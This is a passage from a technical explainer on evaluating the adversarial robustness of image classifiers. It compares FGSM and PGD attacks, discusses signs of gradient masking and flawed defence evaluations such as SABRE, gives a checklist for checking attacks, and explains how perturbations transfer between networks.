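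Agreement within the l-infinity box also says little about other kinds of perturbation. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-32 on images whose pixels an attack had shifted slightly in position. The network scored 55.84% under FGSM and 52.98% under PGD, but only 25.49% under the shifting attack. (The paper gives FGSM a radius of 8/255 and PGD a "radius" of 1/255 for ten iterations, which is probably its step size.)

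In the same experiments, the smoothness of the loss as a function of the weights did not indicate robustness either. The network trained on clean images had the smoothest loss by this measure, but it misclassified every image perturbed by PGD.

### Telling the cases apart

The table separates six cases by what the attacks would show. "Steep" and "flat" describe the gradient's length relative to the change needed to cause an error, and γ is the linearity error.

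| Loss within the budget | Direction agreement | Loss agreement | Outcome agreement | Robust? | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep and straight | High | High | High, with many errors | No | Long gradient, small γ |
| Flat and straight | High | High | High, with few errors | Yes | Short gradient, small γ |
| Flat, but the gradient turns | Low | High | High, with few errors | Yes | Small γ despite a low gradient cosine |
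| Curved, and the gradient turns | Low | Often low | FGSM misses some errors | Varies | Large γ, low gradient cosine, PGD with restarts |
| Masked from one step | Near zero | Low | FGSM fails, PGD succeeds | No | Loss at points along the FGSM step |
| Masked from both attacks | High or low | Can be high | Both fail | No | Gradient-free or transferred attack |

These patterns are typical, but a real network can show different ones on different images. γ can also be large while the gradient cosine is high, if the gradient changes in length but not in direction.

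The flat and straight case is the hardest to confirm, because a network can give the same results when gradient masking makes both attacks fail. A small γ would rule out masking, but masking can also make the gradient search that estimates γ fail. A gradient-free attack provides a separate check.

### A study of PGD trajectories on Fashion-MNIST

The 2026 paper *Geometry Is Not Robustness* tested whether measurements along PGD's path show how robust a network is. It used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and a network with two convolutional layers and about 50,000 weights. One copy trained on clean images, and two others trained on an equal mix of clean loss and PGD-20 loss, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on the 0–1 scale. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the attack is PGD-20 with three random restarts.

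| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

To measure the paths, the study ran PGD-20 once from a random start on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per network. At each step it recorded the loss, the cosine between successive input gradients, and whether the network still classified the image correctly.

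At the first step, the average gradient cosine was 0.758 (standard deviation 0.208 across images) for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 (standard deviation 0.300) for the one trained at 0.2. Although its gradient was less stable, the network trained at 0.2 was slightly more robust at a budget of 0.1 and far more robust at 0.2. The standard network had moderate alignment at the first step but no robustness. Ranking the three networks by gradient alignment would give the wrong order of robustness.

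A flat loss surface could explain the low cosine, because even a small change can greatly alter the direction of a short gradient. The paper similarly suggests that the attack first moves through a flatter region and then settles on a dominant direction, since alignment rose in later steps for the network trained at 0.2.

The step size complicates this comparison because the study sets it to a quarter of the budget. The paper's plots use a test budget of 0.1 unless it says otherwise, so the two cosines were probably measured over the same distance, but the text does not state their budget explicitly. If the study had instead tested each network at its own training budget, the steps for the second would have been twice as long. The cosines correspond to angles of about 41° and 79°, so a gradient turning at the same rate over twice the distance would account for nearly all of the difference.

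The study's claim about loss curves is weaker. The paper contrasts the similar average final losses of the two adversarially trained networks, 0.388 and 0.440, with their 60-point difference in robust accuracy. But that difference appears at 0.2, while the losses come from attacks at 0.1, where the robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points and we would expect similar losses.

The paper prefers a third measure, the number of steps before the network's first error, and says that it clearly separates the networks. For the two adversarially trained networks, the accuracies in the table imply that about 85% and 89% of correctly classified images survive the attack at 0.1, so the number of steps can separate these two only modestly at that budget. Surviving all the steps is also nearly the same as robust accuracy, so some of the separation follows from how the measure is defined.

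One independent researcher ran the study on one dataset and one very small architecture, without AutoAttack. The study also did not run FGSM, so it measured gradient stability and not agreement between the two attacks. Its cosines are a useful counterexample to the idea that a more stable gradient always means a more robust network, but they do not show how often gradient stability and robustness diverge in larger networks.

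### When one step beats many

An iterative attacker can always try the FGSM perturbation first and keep it if they find nothing better, so a well-run iterative attack should cause at least as many errors as FGSM. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used this to test published defences. If the single-step attack causes more errors, the iterative attack has probably become stuck, often because the defence masks its gradients.

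Ordinary PGD does not keep the FGSM perturbation, so FGSM can beat it by chance on individual images, as it did by 2.01 to 1.99 in the first two-pixel example. If FGSM clearly beats PGD over a whole test set, there must be another explanation.

Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

- Attacks without access to the gradient beat attacks with access to it.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.
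- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not cause more errors.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its inventors' iterative attack at a budget of 0.031, but only 67% under perturbations made on a different network, which was the first of the four signs. Athalye and colleagues then used the real encoding to compute the outputs and a smooth substitute to compute the gradients. Accuracy fell to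 30%, below that of adversarial training alone.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, repeats the rule and advises against using FGSM as the only attack. The mistake has persisted. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines SABRE, a defence that filters each input before classifying it. On a speech dataset, SABRE's reported accuracy was 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under PGD-20. The evaluation code had replaced the filter's true gradient with a crude approximation. Correcting one line cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at 8/255.

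A revised version of SABRE contained a rounding function whose gradient had the wrong sign almost everywhere. In a later version, reversing the direction of PGD's steps cut accuracy to 4%. FGSM and PGD could agree closely on such a network because both would follow the same wrong gradient signs.

Passing the test is also weak evidence. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) concludes that its method does not mask gradients, partly because accuracy was 76.31% under PGD-1 and 43.65% under PGD-20. If PGD-1 took only one of PGD-20's short steps, it was much weaker than FGSM, and almost any network would pass. The paper also sampled only 100 random points per image, whereas Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more. Its other results are more reassuring. Accuracy was higher under transferred perturbations (59.17%) than under PGD-20, and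 it fell to zero as the budget grew.

Some defences pass all five tests and still look more robust than they are. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four such cases, in which one term of the attack's loss dominates the gradient and steers it in a poor direction. Changing the loss could expose this problem, but running more steps with the same loss might not.

### A procedure for checking the comparison

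The following checks combine the 2019 guide's advice with later findings. Both attacks should use the same budget and loss, with the network in test mode.

1. **Compare the attacks on each image.** Averages can hide images on which only FGSM succeeds. Plot PGD's loss at every step for some of these images. If the loss does not mostly rise, try a shorter step.
2. **Double the number of steps until the number of errors stops growing.** The guide says that attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of 1/255. Very short runs can mislead, as PGD-3 did on a collapsed network.
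3. **Vary the step size.** Croce and Hein tried seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, and none matched an adaptive one. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) finds that the adaptive version often does no better than a fixed step, so it is worth trying both.
4. **Restart from at least ten random points.** Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the other settings with one restart, then spending the remaining computation on more restarts.
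5. **Change the loss.** On four CIFAR-10 networks, Gowal and colleagues found that one restart for each wrong class beat hundreds of restarts of ordinary PGD.
6. **Add an attack that doesn't use the network's gradient.** Besides SPSA, one option is the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class. These attacks may need over 100,000 queries per image. If they succeed where a tuned PGD fails, masking is likely.
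7. **Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero.** At an l-infinity budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

The second check can mislead when PGD gets stuck in a cycle. PGD with a fixed step size computes each move from its current point alone, so if it returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same cycle forever. *Stop Walking in Circles!* reports that such cycles do occur. The error count then stops growing because the attack keeps revisiting the same points, even if it hasn't found the highest loss. A restart or a different step size can break the cycle.

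If PGD outperforms FGSM once its settings are improved, the original PGD attack was faulty. If PGD still does worse, or a gradient-free attack outperforms both, the network probably masks its gradients. According to the guide, its checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and a defence with unusual components may need an attack designed for it. Comparing networks under FGSM alone can also reverse their ranking, as seems to happen with batch normalisation.

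### Perturbations that transfer to other networks

An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can make a perturbation on a different network and hope that it transfers to the target. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that single-step perturbations transferred between ImageNet networks somewhat better than iterative ones, and they recommended single-step attacks for this purpose. Tramèr and colleagues report that Kurakin's group also concluded that its adversarially trained network should be safe from attackers without access to its weights.

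A common explanation is that an iterative attack overfits to the network it runs on. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) derives an approximation that shows how. For m small steps of size α along the raw gradient, without signs or projection, the two perturbations are

$$\delta_{\text{multi}} \approx \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{m-1} (I + \alpha H)^t g, \qquad \delta_{\text{single}} = \alpha m\, g.$$

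Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue ν, the iterative perturbation is larger than the single-step one by the factor

$$\frac{(1 + \alpha\nu)^m - 1}{m\,\alpha\nu}.$$

With ten steps, this factor is 1.6 when αν is 0.1 and 4.3 when αν is 0.3. Iteration therefore strengthens the parts of the gradient that lie along the source network's most curved directions, as *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) also concludes. Another network may curve in different directions, in which case the extra strength has little effect on it. If H is zero, the two perturbations are identical, so they transfer equally well.

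Later attacks removed much of the single step's advantage in transfer by running the iterations on several networks at once, which favours perturbations that work on all of them. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) found that such perturbations transfer rather easily, contrary to the conclusion from the 2016 results. Poor transfer from a single source network is therefore weak evidence that the target is safe.
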